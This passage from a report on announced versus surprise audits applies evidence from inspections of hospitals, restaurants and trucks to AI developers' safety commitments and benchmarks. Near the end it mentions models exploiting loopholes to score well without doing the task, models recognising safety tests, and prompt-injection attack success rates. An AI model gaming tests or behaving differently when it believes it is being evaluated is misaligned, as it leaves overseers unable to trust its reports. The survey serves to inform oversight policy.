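Telle thinks the letter failed because the agency usually responds to a first violation with a warning. A firm that fixes the problem by the deadline avoids any formal penalty, so it can wait for an audit before complying.

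This would also explain why actual audits worked much better than the announcement. The agency found violations in 26% of firms it had audited the year before, compared with 41% of other firms. The drop was 28 points after a visit and 12 points after a self-audit. Telle points out in *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection* that in the simplest deterrence model, a firm caught violating just pays the penalty and carries on, because its incentives haven't changed. But if the first detection brings only a warning, a firm that has used up its warning has more to lose from the next detection. The audits may also have taught firms what the rules required.

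Self-audits were a poor substitute for visits. The agency randomly assigned firms to a visit or a self-audit and used the same form for both. Visits revealed violations in 54% of firms, compared with only 30% for self-audits. Some firms that didn't report violations may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but an agency that relied on self-audits would still have missed over 40% of the violating firms that visits would have found.

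Fewer violations don't always mean less harm. *Effects of inspections on plants' regulatory and environmental performance* (Telle, 2004) found that Norwegian factories with a higher probability of inspection committed fewer violations but had higher emissions. The study wasn't an experiment, and the regulator may have inspected dirtier factories more often.

### Would the same threat work on an AI developer?

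Warnings seem to work when people expect an audit, the auditor can prove that they broke a rule, and they expect consequences. Norwegian importers had little to fear from a first detection, and Minnesota's high earners could dispute what they owed. This pattern is plausible but not established, because there are few studies and the explanations came after the results.

A large AI developer could easily believe that it would be audited if a regulator had the legal power to audit it and had already audited a competitor, much as the Indonesian auditors started with one village per subdistrict. Under the White House accord, a company can be sure that an audit will happen, but the threat is less convincing because the company hires its own auditor and can choose one who is unlikely to find much.

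Auditors can verify some AI commitments fairly objectively. For example, a developer that promised to run a test before releasing a model should have dated results. The Indonesian audits suggest that missing records won't prove much on their own, because an auditor can't easily distinguish a lost log from a skipped test. A rule that treats a missing log as a violation would avoid this problem, but it would also punish honest mistakes.

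A promise to keep risks below a threshold is more like a high earner's tax return, because both depend on judgement. A developer that is certain to be audited might submit the most favourable risk assessment it can defend and leave the auditor to challenge it. Announcing the audit could then make the developer's risk estimates less cautious. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but the Minnesota result is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

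Penalties are the weakest point of voluntary commitments such as the accord, which sets none. A regulator that can impose penalties could still weaken them by always giving a warning first, as in Norway. Olken's election result also suggests that a penalty works better if it falls on the person responsible, which a fine on a company may not do.

Even if all three conditions hold, the Indonesian result is a reason to expect only modest gains from announcing audits. Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, and most of the losses continued. An auditor who checked a tenth of AI releases would pose a much weaker threat.

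It would be hard to run a similar experiment on AI developers because there are so few large ones. An auditor could instead pick some of a developer's releases at random, announce that it will audit them, and compare them with the rest. But the announcement could also affect how the developer handles the other releases. Olken worried that officials would change their behaviour if they heard about audits in neighbouring villages, so he warned either all the study villages in a subdistrict or none of them. At an AI developer, the same managers may be responsible for both groups. They might take more care with all the releases, which would hide the benefit of the warning, or move staff from the unannounced releases to the announced ones, which would exaggerate it.

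## Does compliance last when the inspection date is known?

Many inspections come with a date, unlike most audit warnings sent to taxpayers. Hospitals often learn it 6 to 12 months ahead, and American truckers hear about some inspection campaigns several months ahead. The notice gives them time to fix problems, but it also lets them comply for the inspection and stop afterwards.

Only a few studies compare announced and unannounced inspections directly, and they mostly find that notice does no measurable harm or even helps. Studies of periods when nobody expects an inspector find much more compliance that is only temporary.

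### Danish hospitals that expected a later visit

In the best-designed comparison, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take up the two days before it. The inspectors came on those days to the 11 announced hospitals but arrived about three months early at the other 12.

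Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly, and made 16,202 assessments. Hospitals with announced inspections fully met the standard in 96.5% of assessments, and those with unannounced inspections did so in 96.0%. After adjustment, the unannounced group did 0.6 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better. The two groups also did not differ significantly on the standards most critical to patient safety.

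The researchers expected violations in 5% of assessments at announced hospitals and 10% at unannounced ones, and calculated that the trial had a 98% chance of detecting a gap that large. They assumed a correlation of 0.01 between assessments within the same hospital, but the actual correlation was 0.11. The more alike a hospital's departments are, the less information each additional assessment adds. By the standard formula, the 16,202 assessments carried as much information as about 2,000 independent ones under the original assumption, but only about 200 at the actual correlation. A rough calculation using the lower figure gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way instead of two, so the trial may not rule out the gap it was designed to detect.

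A bigger problem is that managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare, because the inspectors wouldn't publish the results and the results couldn't affect a hospital's accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that inspections took time away from patients, and Ehlers and colleagues heard rumours that managers had deliberately done nothing, but couldn't confirm them. If nobody prepared, the two groups would look the same even if notice makes a big difference when the results have consequences.

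The trial also couldn't test one of the main arguments for surprise inspections, that hospitals will stay ready all year if they never know the date. The 12 hospitals thought they knew the date, so they had no reason to behave differently from the other 11 until the inspectors arrived.

Australia tried short-notice accreditation assessments in 2017 and then made them mandatory for all public and private hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. The notice might be 48 hours, which gives a hospital time to find its paperwork but not to retrain its staff.

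### Restaurants with an appointment

In 2010 the Salt Lake Valley Health Department in Utah randomly assigned some restaurants to announced inspections and kept others on the usual unannounced ones. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89% and those of an equipment cleanliness violation by 81%, after adjusting for the season, the type of food and other factors. The other restaurants showed no statistically significant change.

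These effects are very large, but the analysis compared each group with its own past, which is weaker than comparing the two groups directly because the control group might also have improved without the analysis detecting it. Restaurants can also easily arrange handwashing and clean equipment for one day, so the result is evidence of lasting compliance only if they didn't expect the inspections that measured it.

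From June 2002, Minneapolis planned to give each restaurant one announced and one unannounced inspection a year. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, 2007) compared 343 unannounced inspections before the announced visit with 157 afterwards. The share of inspections that found a risk of cross-contamination (for example, raw meat touching salad) fell from 20% to 9%. The share that found the person in charge didn't know enough about preventing foodborne disease fell from 43% to 30%. Neither share fell significantly at restaurants that hadn't had an announced inspection.

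Four less serious types of violation also fell, including dirty floors and badly maintained equipment, but these fell at the other restaurants too.

We can't attribute the improvement to the notice alone. Each announced visit began with an in-depth interview about food safety, so a manager who knew more afterwards may have learned it from the inspector. The study also wasn't randomised. Inspectors could decide which restaurants to prioritise, and the ones they chose started with more violations, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

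Customer complaints also rose after announced inspections, from 25.8 to 39.1 per 1,000 restaurant-months, and complaints about foodborne illness rose from 14.6 to 24.9. Reske and colleagues note that announced inspections went disproportionately to large restaurants, which serve more people. This could explain why they had more complaints than other restaurants, but it doesn't easily explain why their complaints increased. Restaurants may also have become more willing to report illness, though the researchers couldn't check this.

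### Truckers who fix their brakes and truckers who go fishing

American inspectors run four *blitzes* a year, checking far more trucks than usual. *Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022) reports that the federal regulator announces the dates of three of them months ahead and keeps the fourth secret. The regulator also publishes which rules the inspectors will focus on in all four.

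Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott used this difference to study almost 10 million truck inspections from 2012 to 2016. The published version, *How do trucking companies respond to announced versus unannounced safety crackdowns* (Balthrop, 2023), reports that companies improved before and during announced blitzes if they could comply cheaply and would find avoidance expensive. These were mostly large companies, which can't park a whole fleet for three days. Small companies tended to avoid the announced blitzes. Unannounced blitzes had no measurable effect on compliance or avoidance.

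The trade article *Announced truck inspection blitzes make lasting gains, researchers say* describes an earlier version of the study. Maintenance improved at least 30 days before an announced blitz, and large companies' gains lasted for weeks afterwards. Gordon reports that announcing an equipment blitz reduced maintenance violations by 1.8% over about two months, while announcing a blitz on driver rules, such as limits on working hours, reduced driver violations by 1.2% for only two weeks.

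Accounts of the study disagree about how many truckers stayed home. The trade article and FreightWaves both give about 5% of one-truck companies, whereas Gordon gives 14–16%. The trucks inspected during announced blitzes were also considerably newer than usual, which suggests that owners of old trucks kept them off the road. Some of the improvement during a blitz could therefore come from the worst trucks being absent. Their absence can't as easily explain the gains in the weeks before and after.

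Balthrop and Scott support announcing most blitzes because the largest 1% of companies drive 59% of the miles. A large company replacing worn brakes across its fleet could easily matter more than a few old trucks staying off the road for three days.

However, their finding about unannounced blitzes is weaker evidence against secrecy than it looks. A company can't prepare for a blitz it doesn't know about, so if the threat of a surprise blitz makes companies more careful, it should do so all year, including in the weeks the researchers used for comparison. Comparing blitz weeks with ordinary weeks would miss this effect.

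### What a restaurant can fix in 84 minutes

Some inspections are officially unannounced but easy to predict. Health inspectors in Las Vegas often check more than one restaurant in the same casino during a visit. The first restaurant is surprised, but the others can hear about the inspector before their turn.

*Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared different inspections of the same restaurant, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in such buildings from 2014 to 2020. Inspectors found 31% more critical violations when a restaurant was inspected first than when it was inspected later. When it was inspected later, an average of about 84 minutes passed between the inspector's arrival and the restaurant's own inspection.

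To check that the warning was responsible, Makofske separated violations that staff could fix quickly from those they couldn't. Staff can start washing their hands properly or clean a work surface within minutes, but they can't fix the plumbing or get rid of an infestation before the inspector reaches them. Surprise inspections found 18–26% more of the quickly fixable violations, depending on how broadly he defined them, and about 5% more of the others, a difference close to zero. The result hardly changed when he looked only at inspections early in inspectors' shifts, before tiredness might cause them to find fewer violations.

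*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles, found a smaller effect. Inspectors recorded about 8% more violations, and 16% more of the most serious kind, on days when they checked only one business in a building than on days when they checked several. The records didn't show which business they inspected first on days with several inspections, so the comparison group included some businesses that had also been surprised. This probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

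These studies show that restaurants can hide everyday violations at very short notice, but not how long the improvement lasts, because inspectors don't return the next day.

The pandemic provided a better test. In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call. Inspectors had to book these calls in advance, while most other food businesses still got surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 businesses that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

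A video call makes some violations harder to see, so Makofske first looked at five rules that staff had to demonstrate on camera, using a thermometer or chemical test strips. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules. The improvement appeared at the first video inspection, which suggests that staff were preparing for the call rather than gradually learning better habits. It disappeared completely when surprise visits resumed.

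Everyday compliance then seems to have worsened. At the first surprise visit after the video inspections, inspectors found 25% more violations in total than before the pandemic, or about 15% more when violations are weighted by severity. Makofske argues that kitchens relaxed because they had come to expect an appointment. By the second surprise visit, the severity-weighted count was close to its pre-pandemic level. The kitchens may have relaxed partly because inspectors could see less on video, so we can't attribute all of the decline in compliance to advance notice.

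### When nobody is due to check

Air pollution allows a more direct test, because satellites can measure it on days when official monitors are off. Under the Clean Air Act, some American monitors record pollution only every sixth day, on a schedule that local governments know. According to Makofske's summary, Zou (2021) found that satellite readings near these monitors were 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which can persuade people to drive less. When the authorities retired some monitors, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others.

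The effect is small, but it recurs every six days. It's hard to explain as a change in what inspectors saw, because the satellites measured pollution the same way throughout.

Scheduled audits of local governments have also produced compliance that didn't last. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) studied municipalities in Puerto Rico, which government auditors check regularly. Corruption was considerably lower where voters would see the audit results shortly before an election. But later audits found no lasting reduction in those municipalities, even though their mayors were more likely to win re-election. The mayors seem to have responded to the timing without becoming more honest in general.

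Truckers can have more accidents when they expect inspectors to leave them alone. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety* (Liang, 2023) matched the inspection records of over 23 million trucks with police crash reports from 1996 to 2018. Immediately after an inspection, a truck's accident rate rose by 44.6%, from about 6.4 to 9.2 accidents per 100,000 trucks, and the increase lasted at least two weeks.

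These were ordinary roadside inspections with no announced date. But inspectors concentrate on trucks they haven't checked recently, and a truck that passes a thorough inspection can get a sticker that protects it from another for about three months. A driver who has just been inspected therefore has good reason to think the next inspection is a long way off. Von Stengel's inspectee, who violates once the inspections have run out, is in a similar position.

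Single-truck accidents increased, as did those linked to reckless driving and loose cargo. In states with less predictable inspection schedules, accidents rose less or even fell. Both findings support Liang's explanation that drivers became less careful.

A badly damaged truck can't be on the road for an inspection, which could make accidents look artificially rare in the days before one and make the rate seem to jump afterwards. To check for this, Liang excluded trucks that had had a serious accident and needed repairs, and reports that the result held up.

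### Why the studies disagree

| Setting | Design | What people knew beforehand | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danish hospitals** | Randomised trial | All expected a particular date, but inspectors came early to 12 of 23 | No significant difference in violations | Not measured |
| **Salt Lake Valley restaurants** | Randomised pilot | An inspection was coming | Far fewer hygiene and equipment violations | Unclear |
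| **Minneapolis restaurants** | Before and after, not randomised | An inspection and interview were coming | Two critical violations fell | Yes, at later surprise visits |
| **Truck blitzes** | Announced and unannounced blitzes compared | The dates of three of four blitzes | Large companies improved and some small ones stayed at home | About two months for maintenance, two weeks for driver rules |
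| **Las Vegas restaurants** | Each restaurant compared with itself | The inspector was already in the building | Surprise inspections found 31% more critical violations | Not measured |
| **Los Angeles food businesses** | Each business compared with itself | An inspector was often already in the building | Surprise inspections found 16% more of the most serious violations | Not measured |
| **Maricopa County kitchens** | Before and after, with a comparison group | The time of a video inspection | 53% fewer violations of five tested rules | No |
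| **American air pollution** | Satellite readings on monitored and other days | Monitors ran every sixth day | Pollution 1.6% lower on monitored days | No |
| **Puerto Rican municipalities** | Audits compared by timing before elections | Audits were regular | Less corruption when results came before an election | No |
| **Recently inspected trucks** | Crash rates before and after inspections | Another inspection soon was unlikely | 44.6% more accidents just after an inspection | The increase lasted at least two weeks |

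The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If an inspector finds fewer violations on an announced visit, the restaurant may have become cleaner or may only have cleaned up for the day. The hospital trial can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither can any other study that relies only on expected visits. The Minneapolis and Maricopa studies can do better because they include later surprise visits. Satellite data and crash reports are better still, because no one can change them by cleaning up before a scheduled visit.

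The kind of compliance matters at least as much. A *lasting repair*, such as fitting new brakes or fixing a refrigerator, costs money once and stays in place. *Adjustable behaviour*, such as washing hands or driving carefully, takes effort every day and can stop as soon as the inspector leaves.

Suppose an inspector visits a restaurant once a year and always finds any violation. The restaurant pays a $100 fine for each one. A new refrigerator part costs $60 and lasts all year, while following a hygiene procedure costs 20 cents a day, or $73 a year.

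If the restaurant knows the inspection date, it replaces the part just before the inspection. The repair lasts because the restaurant has no reason to take the part out again. But it follows the hygiene procedure only on the day of the inspection, which costs it 20 cents.

If the date is secret and equally likely to be any day of the year, the restaurant replaces the part at the start of the year, because waiting risks the fine. It also follows the procedure every day, because the expected fine from skipping it is about 27 cents a day. Compared with a known date, a secret date leads the restaurant to make the repair a little earlier, but to follow the procedure on 365 days instead of one.

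If the procedure costs more than 27 cents a day, keeping the inspection date secret no longer improves hygiene. Announcing the date would then at least secure one day of compliance, as with Lazear's scarce police patrols.

This distinction explains several of the results. In Las Vegas, a short warning changed the violations that staff could fix quickly but barely affected the others. The Maricopa tests covered food temperatures and cleaning solutions, which staff can correct before a video call and then neglect. In the truck study, announcements reduced maintenance violations for much longer than they reduced violations of driver rules.

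This doesn't explain every result. Preventing cross-contamination takes daily effort, yet the improvement in Minneapolis was still present at later unannounced inspections. Training may turn some adjustable behaviour into a habit, or managers may have expected the unannounced inspection the city had promised for later in the year. Liang also found more crashes from poor maintenance just after inspections, since even a well-repaired truck needs someone to check each day that the cargo is secure.

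AI developers' safety commitments involve both one-off and recurring costs. Building a system that automatically records every safety test is mostly a one-off cost, so a company that builds one for an announced audit will probably keep using it. Having experts spend two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour costs about the same for each new model, so a company could choose to do it thoroughly only for the model it expects an auditor to examine.

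Some apparent repairs are also easy to undo in software. A company might build a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but the filter uses computing power and annoys customers when it blocks harmless ones. An engineer could loosen it the day after the audit, which is much easier than removing a truck's new brakes. An auditor who announces the date would therefore need another way to check the filter between visits, such as sending test requests from ordinary customer accounts.

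## Have AI developers changed when outsiders announced that they would be graded?

University researchers and campaign groups have graded AI companies for years. They test publicly available products or score what the companies have published, then release the results. They can't demand records or impose fines, as a government auditor can, so the main penalty for a bad grade is embarrassment. Some companies have responded by disclosing more or by doing better on what the graders measured. There is much less evidence that grading has changed their conduct in other ways.

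### The face-analysis companies that an audit named

In early 2018, *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guesses whether a photo shows a man or a woman. The products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photos and added products from Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

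| Company | Did the first study name it? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IBM** | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Face++** | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **Microsoft** | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **Amazon** | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| **Kairos** | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study released new versions of their software within seven months. Their overall error rates fell by about 6 to 8 percentage points.

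This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in AI, but it is far from an experiment. It covered only five companies, and the researchers chose which ones to name. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might also have been improving from a worse starting point. The obvious alternative explanation is ordinary product work, since face analysis was getting better quickly and the other three companies would have released updates at some point anyway. The biggest improvements were for the group that the audit had highlighted, which suggests that the companies worked on that problem, but that group also had the most errors to remove.

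The first audit surprised the companies. By the second, they knew the task and could guess that somebody would repeat the test, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what it was.

*Saving Face* (2020) tested several companies again, using photos of celebrities. By then Raji and Buolamwini had also named Amazon, which had since released an update. On the task of guessing gender, the gap between Amazon's error rates for the best and worst groups was down to half a percentage point, compared with 19.1 points at Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. Amazon's improvement after it was named makes it more believable that naming companies has an effect. But the study found large gaps at the audited companies on other tasks, and suggested that audits may only motivate companies to fix the task they will be publicly judged on.

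Some of the companies later made much larger changes. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender-guessing feature. The audits had helped make the technology controversial, but the 2020 decisions came within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed. We can't say how much of the change the audits caused.

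### Three rounds of a transparency index

A *foundation model* is a large AI model that can be adapted to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) grades the companies that develop these models only on how much they disclose, and one of its stated aims is to get them to disclose more. A company gets one point for each of 100 *indicators* it satisfies, such as disclosing how much computing power it used to train its main model.

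In the first round, the researchers collected public information themselves and then let the companies dispute their scores before publication. In the second round, they kept the same 100 indicators and asked companies to report on each one, so the companies knew exactly what they would be graded on. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) again asked for reports but rewrote many of the indicators.

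| Round | Companies scored | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | 10 | New | 37 | 54 |
| **May 2024** | 14 | Same as in 2023 | 58 | 85 |
| **December 2025** | 13 | Substantially revised | 41 | 95 |

The 2024 round is good evidence that announcing a test can increase disclosure. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. Three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, got about half their points from new information. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Some of them also changed their conduct modestly by setting up internal processes to gather the information.

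Several companies gained other points by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data. That information is useful, but the companies didn't have to change their practices to provide it.

The 2024 average also makes the industry look better than it was, because it left out developers that didn't send a report. In 2025 the researchers scored six companies that hadn't sent their own reports, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The 2024 approach would have excluded all six from the average.

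A change in who was scored therefore explains some, but not all, of the decline in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six points each. Among the six companies that took part in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

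The revised indicators make even these comparisons uncertain. The 2025 indicators cover more specific information, such as the five largest sources of each kind of training data and whether the questions used to test a model overlap with its training data. A company could therefore lose points despite publishing the same information in both years. To separate the effect of the new indicators from changes in disclosure, somebody would need to score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators. A few cases are clear without this. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

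At least two other factors could explain the gains. The EU was finalising its AI Act, which includes transparency requirements, while companies were preparing their 2024 reports. Business customers may also want this kind of information. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan, Klyman and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports scored much higher, but a company that chooses to write one may have been more open to begin with.

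Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they're right, the index is a weak defence against a general decline in disclosure, because a company falls in the ranking only when it discloses less relative to its competitors.

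### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The deadline was public, and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, kept a public list of the frameworks. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

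| When the framework appeared | Original signatories | Companies that signed later |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the Seoul summit** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | |
| **Later in 2024** | Naver | Magic |
| **Early February 2025** | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft only) | |
| **By March 2025** | | Nvidia |
| **Not by December 2025** | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

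Thirteen of the 16 original signatories had no framework when they signed. Seven of those 13 published one by the deadline, counting xAI's draft, which xAI replaced with a finished version in August 2025.

The deadline clearly affected the timing, because six companies had almost nine months to publish and did so within days of the summit. It's less clear whether the deadline caused them to write frameworks at all. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before anyone signed in Seoul, so competitors already had a model to copy and a reason to look equally responsible. California's legislature had also passed a bill in 2024 that would have required similar documents, though the governor vetoed it, and the EU was drafting a code of practice for AI developers. These pressures could have led companies to write frameworks even without the deadline.

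The number of companies with published policies stopped growing after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 in March 2025, and the updated version in December listed the same 12. Companies that had already missed the deadline apparently saw little to gain from publishing a month sooner. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

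The deadline mainly produced a document, and a framework may commit a company to little. The index's reviewers describe xAI's thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing models. Most companies that published frameworks have since revised them, sometimes weakening their promises, as a later section discusses.

### Commitments without a planned check

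The White House commitments of 2023 show how companies can behave when nobody arranges to check their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence of each in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%.

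Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. Eleven of the 16 published no evidence for any of the three indicators, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on who can access the weights. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Its figures for individual companies fit the lower number.)

A company could score low here without having broken its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have secured its model weights without leaving public evidence.

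High scores can be just as misleading. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps without subtracting points for contradictory ones, because the commitment was too vague to determine how to weigh the two.

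The study can't show what the commitments changed, because it scored each company only once. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments.

The companies also did not know in advance how Wang and colleagues would grade them, so the scores are a useful baseline for promises without an announced check. If someone graded the companies again on the same 30 indicators, an improvement would be easier to interpret, though it might again show only that companies had published more.

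### Grades twice a year

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies repeatedly. According to its two-page summary of the Summer 2026 index, the aim is to create "reputational pressure" by making companies' practices visible and comparable. Companies get plenty of notice, because the index comes out about twice a year and 35 of the 37 indicators were the same as in the previous round. In 2026 the institute sent companies a survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so they had about six weeks to respond.

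A panel of seven experts grades the companies. Anthropic came first in the latest round with 2.66, a C+ on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed, and Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33.

These scores have barely moved in a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded seven of the same companies in summer 2025. Six of them scored slightly higher in 2026, with gains between 0.02 and 0.26, while xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The average rose from 1.40 to 1.47. This small rise may not mean much, because the reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators and the panel gained a new member. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, could also have lowered some companies' scores.

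Disclosure has changed more visibly. The survey includes detailed questions about how companies treat whistleblowers, and Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share information about policies they hadn't published in full. In its answers, OpenAI revealed that outside testers had finished their work on a model only after "some period of broad internal use", a weakness that a less open company could have kept quiet. No other company explained how its external testing related to internal use of the model.

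In Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered it, whereas there was little interest at the beginning. But he has an obvious stake in the index having an effect, and the article gives no example of a decision that the index changed. Cumming (2025) reported five participants in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous round. The number was the same in 2026, and xAI had stopped responding.

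Companies seem to have changed their conduct least where change would be most burdensome. One of the index's longer-standing indicators is whether companies run *human uplift trials*, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. No company had run one for the models the index covered. The reviewers also found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pledges to pause development, knowing that the index would grade their safety frameworks.

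We shouldn't conclude too much about companies' conduct from the index, because it measures so little of that conduct. The institute says it relies mainly on public information, can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

Legal requirements are the main alternative explanation for the improvements. The institute itself notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the US and EU approached. Companies legally required to write a framework would probably have done so without the index.

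Some companies may also reject the grader's standards. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. A company can dismiss a bad grade from a campaign group more easily than one from a neutral body, even if the grade is fair. If its customers dismiss the grade too, the company has little reason to change.

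### Higher scores on a known test

Scores on public tests of AI models, called *benchmarks*, have risen much faster than grades for safety practices. Companies know what is on most of these tests, so they can train their models specifically for them, as Lazear's students studied what they knew would be tested. The best-documented cases involve tests of general ability, but a company could do the same with a safety test.

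*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes determine a public ranking that companies often cite in their marketing. The paper found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

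Picking the best of many results raises a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that submits only one version gets no such boost.

Companies could also learn what the voters liked. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from the site could double its win rate on a test of similar questions, but the model didn't improve on a separate test of general knowledge. Koretz found the same pattern with school exams, and *Saving Face* found it with face analysis.

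The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and said that any company could test models before release. Some of the tuning also has an innocent explanation, since a company that wants people to enjoy using its chatbot would train it to give answers they prefer. But an answer can win votes because it's friendly or nicely formatted rather than correct, so a company that chases votes may end up with a more popular model that is no more accurate.

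A test can also leak without anyone trying to cheat. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real problems in software, and its 500 problems come from public code that companies may collect as training data. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, or at least 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that had memorised the expected answer could pass a test that would reject a different correct solution.

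OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge. Memorisation doesn't explain all of the industry's progress, since models did get better at coding over the same period and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve them. But nobody could tell from a rising score how much better the models had become.

Safety tests also have the problem that a model may recognise them as tests.

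The newest public safety rankings are too recent to show whether companies will respond to them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top".

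Gray Swan is also releasing 12 new safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia. One of Nvidia's models did worst on the tracker's test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. These attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time. Because Nvidia helped write the new benchmarks, a good score from its next model wouldn't be enough to show that the model had become harder to manipulate. Gray Swan would also need to test it with attacks that Nvidia hasn't seen.

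## What have official AI tests, audit laws and inspection powers changed so far?

Public graders can judge AI companies only on what the companies publish or sell. Governments can negotiate access to a model before its release, and the EU can now demand it. Official testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. Most of the laws are too new for anyone to know whether the threat of enforcement has changed what companies do.

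### Repairs after government tests

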